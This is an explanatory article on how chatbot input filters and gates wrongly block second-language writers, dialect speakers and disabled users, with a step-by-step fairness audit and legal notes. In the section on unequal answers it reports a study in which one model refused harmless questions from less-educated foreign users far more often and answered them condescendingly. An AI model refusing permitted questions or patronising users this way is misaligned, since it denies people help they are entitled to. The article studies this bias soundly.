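One argument for checking mixed-language messages more carefully is security. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that models can become less safe when an attacker mixes languages in a harmful request. But the danger comes from the request, so it calls for a content filter that understands the languages involved. Blocking every mixed-language message would also block harmless ones, such as a bilingual person's question about their rent.

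### Messages in another language

An English-only filter can't measure the quality of a message written entirely in another language. LLM Guard's gibberish classifier has no label for correct text in another language, so it must put even a perfect French question in one of its usual classes. A perplexity filter also produces a score, but it reflects how well the filter's model predicts French and how its tokeniser splits the words, as NVIDIA's warning about its own English-only rules suggests.

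Such a filter might block a well-written question and let nonsense through. Its effect may also vary by language, so good results in Spanish would not show that Arabic speakers can use the service.

Rejecting other languages makes more sense if the chatbot or the staff behind it can't handle them. A language check is then the right tool, because it can identify the problem without flagging the message as gibberish. Safety is a weaker reason for a general ban on other languages. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests in ten languages to 61 model configurations, and 22 of them were least safe in English.

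### Unequal answers from the chatbot itself

Removing a gate doesn't guarantee that second-language writers will get the same answers as other people. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three language models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with and without a short user biography before each question. The table gives the percentage of questions each model refused to answer.

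| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Claude refused less-educated foreign users about three times as often as users with no biography. Neither less education nor a foreign background had much effect alone, and the other two models showed no similar increase. In one case, Claude declined to tell a less-educated Russian user what kind of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, but answered "nuclear" when the question came without a biography.

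Answers could be worse even when a model did not refuse. On the questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users whose biographies described them as non-native speakers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also reviewed the refusals and judged Claude's language towards less-educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking 43.74% of the time.

The experiment varied the users' biographies but not the questions, so it doesn't measure the effect of grammatical errors in a request. Some biographies were also written in imitation broken English, such as a fictional villager's "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" The refusal rates may therefore reflect the stated background, the grammar or the caricature, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the exaggerated biographies may have inflated the results. They also tested pairs of similarly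 worded biographies that differed only in education, and Claude was still significantly less accurate for the less-educated users than without a biography.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the refusal rates may not apply to a current chatbot. An operator could test its own chatbot by asking the same questions in Standard English and in learners' English, without any user biography, and comparing the refusals and the accuracy of the answers.

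## Checking the effect on disabled users

A disability may affect every message a person writes, whereas a second-language writer's errors usually become rarer with practice. Nobody appears to have tested a language-quality gate on disabled users' messages. The available studies measured how disabled people write and speak, how often speech recognition transcribes their speech incorrectly, and how related classifiers score text about disability.

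The messages in this table are invented versions of the housing benefit question. The third column contains predictions based on how each gate works.

| Source of the difference | Possible message | Gate most likely to block it | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyslexia | "My housing benifit hasnt arived. Who shoud I contact?" | Perplexity filter | Misspellings |
| Aphasia | "The house money, it's not the, who I phone?" | Perplexity filter or gibberish classifier | Perplexity of transcribed speech |
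| English learned after a sign language | "Housing benefit not arrive. Contact who?" | Gibberish classifier | Missing words, in Swedish |
| Communication aid | "benefit late help phone" | Gibberish classifier | Nothing directly relevant |
| Motor impairment | "My housingg benefit has mot arrived" | Perplexity filter | Nothing directly relevant |
| Dictation with a stutter or slurred speech | "my how my house sing benefit has not a rived" | Gibberish classifier, sometimes a tone gate | Transcription errors |

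### Spelling and typing

In *Beyond Spelling*, Oliv and Hallin (2026) asked 53 Swedish adolescents, 16 of whom had dyslexia, to explain a favourite sport or game aloud and later in handwriting. Those with dyslexia differed significantly from the others only in spelling, not in grammar, length or content.

Suppose one writer misspells 8% of words and another misspells 1%. If the errors are independent, a 14-word message from the first writer has a 69% chance of containing a misspelling, compared with 13% for the second. A single misspelling could be enough to block the message, because one extra letter can multiply a short message's perplexity several times over.

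A gate that reacts only to grammar should affect people with dyslexia less than one that also reacts to spelling. *Language skills of adults with dyslexia in English as a foreign language* reports that adults with dyslexia made more spelling errors than other adults, but no more errors of grammar, meaning or punctuation.

Spellcheckers correct many of these errors but can miss a wrong word that is correctly spelled. *Confronting Lexical Choice and Error Distribution in Written French* cites a report that university students with dyslexia may confuse small words such as "which" and "with" or leave words out under pressure. It also cites studies in which such students' texts still had more errors than other students' after proofreading. Asking users with dyslexia to check their message and try again may therefore not help.

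A motor impairment can produce similar text. Someone with a tremor may hold a key too long and type "goodd", or hit the key next to the intended one. These typos should have the same effect on perplexity, though how often they occur in messages to chatbots is unknown.

The effect on people who use communication aids is harder to predict. These devices let people choose letters, words or symbols, sometimes with their eyes or a single switch. Because each choice takes effort, a user may leave out every word the reader can guess, and a gibberish classifier may flag the result as word salad. However, many aids suggest likely next words, and a person who accepts the suggestions may write more predictable text than average.

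### Missing and unexpected words

Aphasia is a language impairment usually caused by a stroke. In *Clinical efficacy of pre-trained large language models through the lens of aphasia*, Cong, LaCroix and Lee (2024) recorded the surprisal that five language models assigned to transcripts of 441 people with aphasia and 341 without it retelling the story of Cinderella. The table shows three of GPT-2's scores, with approximate perplexities that assume the scores use natural logarithms.

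| Speaker | Words | Surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without aphasia | "and they get married and live happily ever after" | 3.04 | 21 |
| With aphasia | "okay let's something there to get everybody around it" | 6.26 | 523 |
| With aphasia | "very nice, little girl and her bag and" | 6.86 | 953 |

A perplexity limit of 500 would block both speakers with aphasia but not the other speaker, whose perplexity is far below it. The limit of about 1,000 that Alon and Kamfonas found would let all three through, though one of the speakers with aphasia would only just pass.

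The researchers chose these sentences as illustrations, but the groups differed in the same direction. All five models gave higher surprisal to speech from people with aphasia, and the scores were higher for people with more severe aphasia. A classifier using all five models' scores correctly identified whether a speaker had aphasia 92% of the time, compared with 71% using GPT-2's scores alone.

A perplexity filter calculates a number that researchers are developing as a diagnostic tool. *Evaluating the utility of large language models* uses surprisal to detect aphasic language, and *The structure of spontaneous speech changes in Alzheimer's disease* describes perplexity as a reliable marker of cognitive decline. The Alzheimer's study explains that language models learn mostly from people without such conditions, so a high score indicates language that differs from theirs.

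The aphasia results come from speech, and people may type differently. The closest evidence from writing concerns schizophrenia. Alqahtani, Sarioglu Kayi and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of Schizophrenia Language*, analysed an existing set of short essays by 188 native English speakers with and without the condition. GPT-2 gave lower probabilities to the writing of people with schizophrenia, which suggests that a perplexity filter would block their writing more often. Their essays were also shorter, averaging 110 words against 141.

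For many Deaf people who sign, English is a second language, so plain vocabulary may lower the perplexity of their writing while grammatical errors raise it, as with other learners. In *Written products and writing processes*, a study of Swedish children, deaf and hard-of-hearing children sometimes left out short grammatical words, but hearing children who had grown up with deaf parents and also knew sign language did not. The deaf children therefore probably omitted these words because they had less access to unstressed words in speech, not because they were copying the grammar of sign language.

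A gibberish classifier may penalise those missing words, but spelling alone need not put Deaf users at a disadvantage. *Orthographic representations in American Sign Language fingerspelling* cites research in which deaf signers spelled as accurately as hearing people, especially if they had learned to sign early. They sometimes made different mistakes from hearing people, such as "worb" for "word", where the wrong letter looks like the right one.

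### When speech recognition writes the message

People who can't easily type may dictate, and some of them have a stutter or slurred speech, which a speech recogniser may transcribe wrongly. The gate then scores the recogniser's mistakes as if the user had made them.

Researchers measure these mistakes with the word error rate, the number of words that the recogniser changes, drops or adds, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. *J-j-j-just Stutter* (Sridhar and Wu, 2025) tested OpenAI's recogniser Whisper on 2,621 three-second podcast clips. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) compared 11 recognisers on 3,430 samples of speech from people who stutter. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) and *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) cover dysarthria, in which poor muscle control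 makes speech slurred or slow.

| Speech | Recogniser | Word error rate | Errors in a 14-word message | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | Whisper v3 | 23.0% | 3.2 | Sridhar and Wu |
| Stuttered | Whisper v3 | 42.0% | 5.9 | Sridhar and Wu |
| Stuttered | Canary, the best of 11 | 13.9% | 1.9 | Toyin and colleagues |
| Very mild dysarthria | Whisper, trained on dysarthric speech | 7.1% | 1.0 | *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* |
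| Mild dysarthria | Whisper | 19.6% | 2.7 | *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* |
| Severe dysarthria | Whisper | 68.4% | 9.6 | *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* |

Only rows from the same source are directly comparable. Whisper's error rate for fluent speech is unusually high because three-second clips give it little context, but it still made nearly twice as many errors on stuttered speech. The gap between mild and severe dysarthria is even larger.

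The kind of error also matters. When a speaker in the study by Toyin and colleagues stuttered while saying "I had therapy", Canary produced "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." Another recogniser, which is better at preserving repeated sounds, produced "i had the ta the ta they they a rapi". A gibberish classifier would be more likely to block the second version. The first might pass, but the chatbot would then respond about tapes instead of therapy.

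Even a perfectly accurate transcript can cause problems if it keeps every repetition, as a speech therapist might want it to. An operator can choose a speech recogniser that removes repetitions if it provides its own dictation, but not if users rely on the dictation built into their phones.

Whisper also sometimes invents words. Sridhar and Wu found that version 2 invented text in 14% of stuttered clips and 3.3% of fluent ones, while version 3 did so in 2.9% and 0.9%. Version 3 changed "aircraft hummin" to "aircraft handguns", which could make a content filter flag a word the speaker never said. It transcribed a stuttered "earth" as "oink" six times in a row. A perplexity filter might pass that transcript, because repetition lowers perplexity, but a gibberish check like the one that rejects "Fox fox fox." would probably reject it.

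### Autistic writing

Some autistic people report that teachers or software have mistaken their writing for a machine's. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested this by running about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text by GPT-2. One group of posts came from 13 forums about autism, where most writers appeared to be autistic, and the other came from 12 general forums with similar personal stories.

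The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The autism-forum posts were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so the researchers repeated the test on about 33,000 posts, each cut to 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, a statistically significant difference.

Chambers and Kelley could not confirm who was autistic. They suspect that the real gap is larger, since each group probably included some people who belonged in the other. Some posts may also have been machine-written. Results from one old detector are also weak evidence about newer ones.

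Perplexity, which matters more for a fluency gate, was nearly equal in the two groups, and if anything slightly higher in the autism forums. A perplexity filter would probably have blocked similar shares of both. Some descriptions of autistic language call it formal and repetitive, which would lower perplexity, while others mention invented words and unusual phrases, which would raise it. These tendencies may have offset each other, so some individuals could have very high scores even though the averages were similar. All the posts were at least 1,000 characters long, so the study doesn't show how a gate would score a short question.

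There is less evidence about tone. Venkit and Wilson warn in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (2021) that software may misjudge the emotions of autistic people, who may express them differently in writing. Venkit and Wilson did not test messages written by autistic people, but VADER's scoring makes the concern plausible, because polite words such as "appreciate" raise a message's score and a direct writer may leave them out.

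### Messages that mention a disability

A tone gate can also penalise people for naming their condition. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson et al., 2020) reports that the toxicity model Perspective scored "I am a person" at 0.08, "I am a deaf person" at 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" at 0.62. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would have blocked the last of these sentences.

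The effect was much smaller in ordinary text. When the researchers replaced "he" or "she" in 1,000 Reddit sentences with phrases for disabled people, the average score rose by 0.007 for phrases that disability organisations recommend and 0.057 for phrases they discourage. Short statements about oneself may be affected more because they contain little else for the classifier to score.

The training data is a likely cause. In a large collection of online comments, annotators labelled 21% of those mentioning mental illness as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Comments about mental illness also mentioned guns, drugs and homelessness unusually often.

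Venkit and Wilson found a similar problem in VADER, the word-list program behind LLM Guard's sentiment scanner. They inserted different descriptions of people into neutral sentences. Sentences based on "I am a student" averaged -0.31 when they included clinical terms such as "depression" and "hearing loss", and 0.03 when they included words such as "tall". At the scanner's sample threshold of 0, a typical sentence with a clinical term would fail. Sentences about having a disabled friend averaged 0.15, presumably because "friend" is a positive word on VADER's list.

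This is a serious flaw in a gate for a disability benefits office, whose users must name their conditions. The problem will remain unless someone changes VADER's word list.

Commercial toxicity classifiers may have improved. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 25 comments that were not prejudiced against disabled people, some of which described living with a disability. Disabled people rated the toxicity of these comments at 2.55 out of 10 on average, while the average ratings from Perspective, OpenAI's classifier and Microsoft's ranged from 1.34 to 2.21. The study used a small sample and did not retest the 2020 sentences, but it gives no sign that these classifiers were still too harsh on average.

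The same classifiers underrated real abuse. Disabled people rated 175 prejudiced comments at 7.07 on average, but Perspective rated them at 3.34. Language models asked to score prejudice could make the opposite error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 6.6 out of 10 to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while disabled people gave it 1.33. An operator who uses a language model to judge tone should therefore test it on messages that report abuse.

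In *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), some disabled social media users similarly feared that AI filters would remove reclaimed words and ordinary conversations about disability. Their fears don't measure how often filters make these mistakes, but people who expect a filter to block them may stop writing about their condition.

### Why averages hide disabled users

Suppose a service receives 100,000 legitimate messages, and 500 come from people with severe aphasia or dysarthria. If the gate blocks 80% of these users' messages and 2% of everyone else's, the overall false positive rate is 2.39%. A test that left these users out would give 2%, and few operators would notice the difference. A random sample of 1,000 messages would include only about five from these users.

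Putting all disabled users in one category would not solve the problem, because a gate that blocks misspellings may have no effect on a wheelchair user who types without difficulty. Even people with the same condition vary. *Reasoning Beyond Transcription* (2026) divided recordings of children who stutter into four bands by how often their speech was disrupted. AI systems drew conclusions from the recordings with fairly stable accuracy in the lower bands, but were less accurate in the highest one.

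Test data rarely records who is disabled, so Chambers and Kelley had to guess from the forum who was disabled. Developers may even remove text written by the people most affected. Phutane and colleagues cite research in which disabled people appear as outliers in training data, and developers discard outliers as noise.

Careful studies can also leave out people with more than one disability. Oliv and Hallin excluded adolescents with a developmental language disorder, autism or ADHD to isolate the effect of dyslexia. Yet they cite estimates that between 17% and 71% of people with dyslexia or a developmental language disorder have both. More than half of the 170 disabled people in Phutane and colleagues' research reported more than one disability.

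Disabled people may also send a disproportionate share of messages. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes them as early and intensive users of language models.

### Why one person may be blocked almost every time

A false positive rate of 5% could mean that every user loses one message in twenty or, if all users write equally often, that one user in twenty loses every message. The second pattern is plausible for disabled users because the feature that triggers the gate may appear in everything they write.

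For someone with severe dysarthria, Whisper's error rate implies nine or ten errors in a typical 14-word message. A second attempt, or a message on another subject, will probably contain about as many. Someone with aphasia may be unable to supply a missing verb, however many times the gate rejects the message. A person with dyslexia is more likely to get through sometimes, since a short message may contain no misspellings.

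An audit therefore has to count blocked people as well as blocked messages.

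## How to audit a gate for unequal blocking

The procedure below adapts methods from audits of content filters, speech recognisers and language models. An operator only needs to send messages to the gate and record the results, so the procedure works even if the supplier keeps the software secret.

### Step 1: State what the gate is for

The gate's purpose determines which blocks are mistakes. If a benefits office wants to stop machine-generated attack strings, blocking a real question about benefits is a mistake, however the question is written. A purpose like "improving quality" is too vague to test. If the office means that its chatbot can't answer badly written messages, it can test this by switching the gate off, sending those messages to the chatbot and asking a benefits officer to judge the answers.

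The speech recognition audit in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) also starts by defining the setting, the expected users, the varieties they speak and the level of risk, before anyone collects test material.

Before the audit, the operator should also write down how large a gap between groups it would accept, because an operator that waits for the results may be tempted to call whatever gap it finds small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which describes a way to detect changes in a model's behaviour, fixes such limits in advance.

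### Step 2: Collect legitimate messages from real users in each group

The best test messages are ones that people sent because they needed something. The operator has to save these messages before the gate scores them, since the chatbot's records contain only the messages that passed. The operator should remove names and reference numbers but leave the spelling and punctuation alone.

To compare groups, the operator must also know who wrote each message, and it can either ask people or infer it.

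Asking people directly gives more reliable labels. But *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points to privacy rules and people's unwillingness to disclose demographic information as obstacles, and a claimant may be especially reluctant to tell a benefits office about a disability. Some groups may decline more often than others, a problem that *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) discusses. An audit should therefore report how many people did not answer.

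Inferring each writer's group lets an audit cover everyone, but wrong labels can hide a gap. Suppose a gate blocks 10% of dialect speakers' messages and 5% of other people's. If 30% of the people a program labels as dialect speakers are not, and 5% of the people it puts in the other group are dialect speakers, the measured rates would be 8.5% and 5.25%, a gap of 3.25 percentage points instead of 5. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found the same kind of shrinkage when it used inferred race in insurance data from North Carolina, even when most of the labels were right.

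Inferring dialect from the messages themselves could exaggerate the gap in blocking rates. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) took 100 excerpts from interviews with speakers of African American English (AAE). A linguist searched each excerpt for five grammatical features of AAE and found none of them in 37. A program that relied on those features would miss many AAE speakers and keep the messages with the most dialect.

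Language models are also unreliable at identifying dialects. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on identifying nine national varieties of English. Even leading models were right only about 70% of the time, and none reached 40% for Canadian English.

*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) describes a compromise that gives each person a probability of belonging to each group instead of a single label. This avoids some false certainty, but an auditor still can't tell how a person writes from their race.

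For most operators, the best choice is probably to pay volunteers who agree to state their group for the audit only. Community groups, disability organisations and adult education colleges could help find them. The sample will be smaller than one from the service's logs, and volunteers may write more formally than usual. De Timmerman and colleagues used only interviews in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker, because people may use more standard language with a stranger. An operator could reduce this effect by letting a community group run the sessions and asking volunteers to use their own phones to write about a real problem.

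### Step 3: Build paired prompts and ask speakers to check them

Real messages show how often the gate blocks each group, but the groups may be writing about different things. Paired prompts remove that difference because both versions say the same thing in different dialects. The operator can use a language model to write the dialect versions or start from messages that dialect speakers wrote.

An operator can quickly produce thousands of pairs with machine-written dialect, but the result may depend on which model wrote the text. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared interviews with AAE speakers to imitations by three models. People used "ain't" about 85 times per 10,000 sentences, while Gemma used it 254 times, Llama 159 times and GPT-4o-mini less than once. All three models used the habitual "be" less than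 half as often as people did. A gate that reacts to "ain't" would look much worse in a test written by Gemma than in one written by GPT-4o-mini.

Some evidence favours machine-made text. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), people judged AAE written by language models to be similar to AAE written by humans, and mostly not mocking. The models could still use a feature too often overall, since a sentence can sound convincing by itself.

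Fixed conversion rules can also produce unnatural text. One earlier method that Oh and colleagues examined turned "Do you have any tips" into "Thou have any tips" for Irish English, and Irish annotators called the result archaic. Oh and colleagues had native linguists check and revise the rules, and native speakers preferred the resulting text in 98.8% of comparisons with the earlier method. The researchers did not compare the text with real messages, so it may still differ from what people write.

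Starting with a real message and then rewriting it in Standard English is safer than the reverse, because any artificial wording will be in the version that language models handle best. The rewrite should keep the original's length, tone and punctuation, or the test will measure tidiness as well as dialect. For a second-language writer, the rewrite should correct only the grammar. For someone who dictates, the original should be the speech recogniser's output, and the rewrite should be what the person said.

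Speakers who did not write the pairs should then check whether both versions in each pair ask for the same thing and whether someone would really write them. An automatic check can help compare what the versions ask for, but not judge whether someone would really write them.

### Step 4: Test the gate with the settings that users face

The audit should test the gate as it runs in the live service, so that the results reflect what users experience. It should use the same threshold and scoring model, score whole messages or single sentences as the live gate does, and include any language detector or spellchecker that runs before the gate.

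The operator should save the scores as well as the verdicts, because the scores show whether a different threshold would help. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) recorded both in an audit of five commercial content filters. On a set of mostly veiled hate speech, Perspective scored a hateful sentence above a harmless one about 83% of the time. But it missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences and flagged just 1.2% of the harmless ones, so a lower threshold would probably have worked better. On another set, Google's filter ranked such pairs correctly only 52% of the time, which is close to chance, so no threshold could have fixed it.

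If the operator changes the threshold, it should choose the new one using half of the messages and test it on the other half.

### Step 5: Compare false positive and detection rates

In this invented example, an operator sends 1,000 pairs of legitimate messages through a gate, each pair from a different person:

| | Standard English version blocked | Standard English version passed |
|---|---|---|
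| Dialect version blocked | 20 | 40 |
| Dialect version passed | 10 | 930 |

The false positive rate is 6% for dialect and 3% for Standard English. McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the difference. It ignores the 950 pairs in which both versions had the same result and uses the 50 in which only one version passed. If dialect made no difference, those 50 should split roughly evenly. The calculation is:

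(40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 900 / 50 = 18

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 18 or more about twice in 100,000 tests. The gap is therefore very unlikely to be an accident. The 95% confidence interval for its size runs from 1.6 to 4.4 percentage points.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for these calculations. The software subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, a common correction that would give 16.8 here. When fewer than 25 pairs have different results, it uses an exact calculation instead. With only 100 pairs, for example, the same rates would give 4 blocked only in dialect and 1 blocked only in Standard English. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven 37.5% of the time, so the operator would learn very little.

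An audit that compares separate messages from two groups usually needs more data. This table shows how many messages it needs from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| False positive rates to tell apart | Messages needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 6% | about 8,200 |
| 5% and 7.5% | about 1,470 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 5% and 20% | about 70 |

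The 430 comes from a standard formula. For each rate p, the operator calculates p × (1 − p), which gives 0.0475 for 5% and 0.09 for 10%. The operator then multiplies the sum by 7.85 (a constant for this level of certainty) and divides by the square of the difference between the rates (0.05² = 0.0025). The result is about 432.

Pairing can reduce the number needed, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to statistics for testing language models. If the gate blocked only the dialect version in 6% of pairs and only the Standard English version in 1%, the difference would again be 5 points, but about 210 pairs would be enough.

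All these figures assume that the messages are independent, which they are not if one person writes several. Miller found a similar problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. Allowing for it made the standard error, a measure of a result's uncertainty, up to three times as large. If the 1,000 pairs in the example came from a few people and the standard error tripled, the interval would run from about −1.1 to 7.1 points, and the operator could not rule out equal treatment. The 430 messages should therefore come from about 430 people. If 43 people wrote ten each and the gate treated all of a person's messages alike, the audit would have only 43 independent results.

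The operator should also measure the detection rate for each group. For a gate against machine-generated attacks, it can add the same attack string to both versions of each pair. If the gate catches 95% of the attacks in both versions but wrongly blocks twice as many harmless dialect messages, the extra blocking of dialect speakers adds no security.

### Step 6: Add a matched-typo control

To see why the gate blocks more dialect messages, the operator can also test Standard English messages with enough random typos to differ from the originals as much as the dialect versions do. Kim and colleagues used this control in their dialect audit, with five random sets of typos so that the result didn't depend on a single set.

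Suppose the gate in the invented example blocks 3% of the original messages, 5% of the versions with typos and 6% of the dialect versions. About two of the three extra percentage points for dialect could then come from unfamiliar spelling or wording in general, and the remaining point from the dialect itself. If the typos had no effect, the gate would be reacting to something more specific to the dialect, and a spellchecker would be unlikely to help.

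The typo control is harder to interpret for a perplexity filter, because a single typo can raise perplexity more than a dialect's grammar does. A high block rate for the typo version would not excuse the gate, because people with dyslexia or a tremor make such errors too. It would be evidence that the gate blocks them.

### Step 7: Repeat the audit after each change

A new scoring model, threshold, language detector or dictation tool can change who gets through. Hartmann and colleagues ran two of their experiments in spring 2024 and again that summer, with consistent results, but they warn that commercial services may change over time. Three of the five suppliers did not disclose the date of their model, so their customers might not know when to retest and should run the audit on a schedule.

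After changing a gate, the operator should send the same messages through the old and new versions and compare the two verdicts on each message. If the gate uses a language model, the operator should also run the old version twice, because two runs of an unchanged model can differ. A difference between versions means little if it is no larger than the difference between those two runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a test of this kind for the same reason.

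Each audit should include some new messages, because a supplier that has seen the old ones may have trained its model on them, and because slang and the names of benefits will change.

### Count people as well as messages

A claimant may need to send several messages to finish one task, so a moderate false positive rate can become a serious obstacle. This table shows the rates at which an image-prompt filter blocked harmless prompts in Standard English and Chicano English, and what would happen to a person who sent three messages through a gate with the same rates.

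| | Standard English | Chicano English |
|---|---|---|
| Messages wrongly blocked | 15.58% | 43.75% |
| All three pass, if blocks are independent | 60% | 18% |
| All three blocked, if blocks are independent | 0.4% | 8% |
| All three pass, if the gate blocks each person always or never | 84% | 56% |
| All three blocked, if the gate blocks each person always or never | 16% | 44% |

If each message is blocked or passed independently, the chance that all three pass is 0.8442³, or about 60%, in Standard English and 0.5625³, or about 18%, in Chicano English.

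But one person's blocks are not independent, because whatever triggered the gate once will probably be in that person's next message too. In the extreme case, shown in the last two rows, more people finish without any trouble, but 44% of the Chicano English writers never get through.

Real gates will usually fall between these extremes, and an overall false positive rate can't show where. The operator should ask at least some volunteers for several messages on different subjects. It can then report what share of the people in each group the gate blocked at least once and what share it blocked every time.

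### Comparing more than two groups

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues proposed a protocol for comparing how well a filter serves different language communities. They recommend measuring wrongful blocking and missed harm together, and treating the gap between the best- and worst-served groups as a main result. They tried it in eleven languages on five openly available content filters, three of which were guard models (PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard).

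The Hindi results show why an audit needs both measures. The table gives the percentage of harmless but hateful-looking sentences that each filter flagged and the percentage of veiled hate that it missed.

| Filter | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Hindi: harmless flagged | Hindi: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 | 60.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 | 42.1 | 57.7 | 18.6 |
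| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26.2 | 8.6 | 19.9 | 77.1 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7 | 0.7 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

The Hindi sentences were in Latin letters, but the word list's Hindi entries were in another script, so the filter matched none of the sentences. An audit that counted only false positives would have rated the filter perfectly fair to Hindi speakers.

A more capable filter can also widen the gap between languages. The larger Qwen3Guard model was much better than the smaller one at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones in nine languages, but it was barely better in Arabic and no better in Hindi. An operator who checked only the average after an upgrade would miss this.

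Chance inflates the measured gap between the best and worst groups. If a filter had a true error rate of 10% for each of ten groups, and the audit had 100 messages from each, the best and worst measured error rates would still differ by 9.2 points on average. With 400 messages from each group, the average difference would be 4.6 points. With only two groups and 100 messages from each, it would be 3.4 points.

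Sabadin and colleagues estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce by shuffling the results among the groups thousands of times and recording the gap each time. For the word list, the share of harmless sentences flagged differed by 52.7 points between the languages flagged most and least often, while chance alone would produce a gap of only about 8.5. PolyGuard's gap was 12.3 points, but chance alone would produce about 12.6, so there was no evidence that it flagged harmless sentences unequally.

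For a filter with a 10% error rate, they recommend about 200 cases per group to detect a group whose rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 if the difference is 5 points. The 800 is larger than the 430 above partly because the starting rate is higher and the audit has to pick out one group among several.

Testing many groups separately also creates false alarms. If an operator ran 20 independent comparisons on a fair gate at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one significant result would be 64%. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of training-data filters and guardrails, corrects for this when comparing how often these tools flag text about different identities. Chandrahas's software includes similar corrections.

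Sabadin and Harding co-founded Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and Kingston advises it. So they have a commercial interest in their wider argument that filters should judge behaviour instead of vocabulary. But they didn't test any of the company's products, and their advice on statistics doesn't depend on that argument.

### How audits give false reassurance

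Averages can hide what happens to small groups, and complaints are an even weaker guide. Someone who could not get a message past the gate may be unable to write a complaint, or may not realise that the gate was the cause. Suppose a gate blocks 300 second-language writers and 100 native speakers, and 2% of the first group and 20% of the second complain. An auditor who counted only the 6 complaints from second-language writers and the 20 from native speakers might conclude that the gate blocked more native speakers.

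The service's own records can understate unequal blocking once blocked people give up. If a gate always blocks the same 30 learners out of 100, its false positive rate for learners is 30% in the first month. If those 30 then stop writing, the rate falls to zero in the second month, although the gate hasn't changed. An operator should therefore check how many people from each group still use the service, and ask those who left why they did.

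Edited test messages lack the features that trigger a gate. Staff who write sample questions tend to use complete sentences with full stops, and a contractor may correct the spelling in old messages before handing them over. The operator should compare a sample of the test messages with the originals and reject the set if anyone has edited them.

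## When the law treats a gate as discrimination

If an audit finds that a gate blocks groups unequally, whether the gate is unlawful still depends on the country, which group loses the most messages and how good the operator's reason is. The rulings discussed here apply to chatbot gates only by analogy, because they all concerned other matters, such as driving tests, school lessons, benefit forms and police software. An operator facing a complaint should therefore ask a lawyer to look for newer decisions.

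### The usual questions

Laws on disparate impact, which British and EU lawyers call indirect discrimination, mostly follow the same steps:

1. The operator applies a neutral rule to everyone. A gate with one threshold for all messages is such a rule.
2. The rule puts a protected group at a greater disadvantage. A difference in false positive rates is the obvious evidence.
3. The operator has to justify the rule. Security is a legitimate aim, but the operator must also show that the gate contributes to it.
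4. The court asks whether something less excluding would have worked as well.

Suppose a gate blocks 8% of second-language writers' messages and 2% of everyone else's, and in six months it has caught no attack that the content filter missed. The operator would lose at the third step. If the gate had caught 300 such attacks, the case would move to the fourth step, where the operator would have to explain why it blocked suspicious messages instead of passing them to staff.

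### Why bad grammar is not enough

Discrimination law seldom protects grammar or dialect as such. Someone who is blocked for careless typing has no claim, even if the block was unreasonable. A claimant has to connect the writing to a characteristic the law protects, usually disability, race or national origin.

The connection between a person's writing and a protected characteristic is close when dyslexia causes the misspellings. It is looser for a second-language writer, because other people of the same national origin may write perfect English. A speaker of African American English (AAE) would base a claim on race. A speaker of Geordie, the dialect of Newcastle in northern England, would have little basis for a claim, because British law does not protect people by region.

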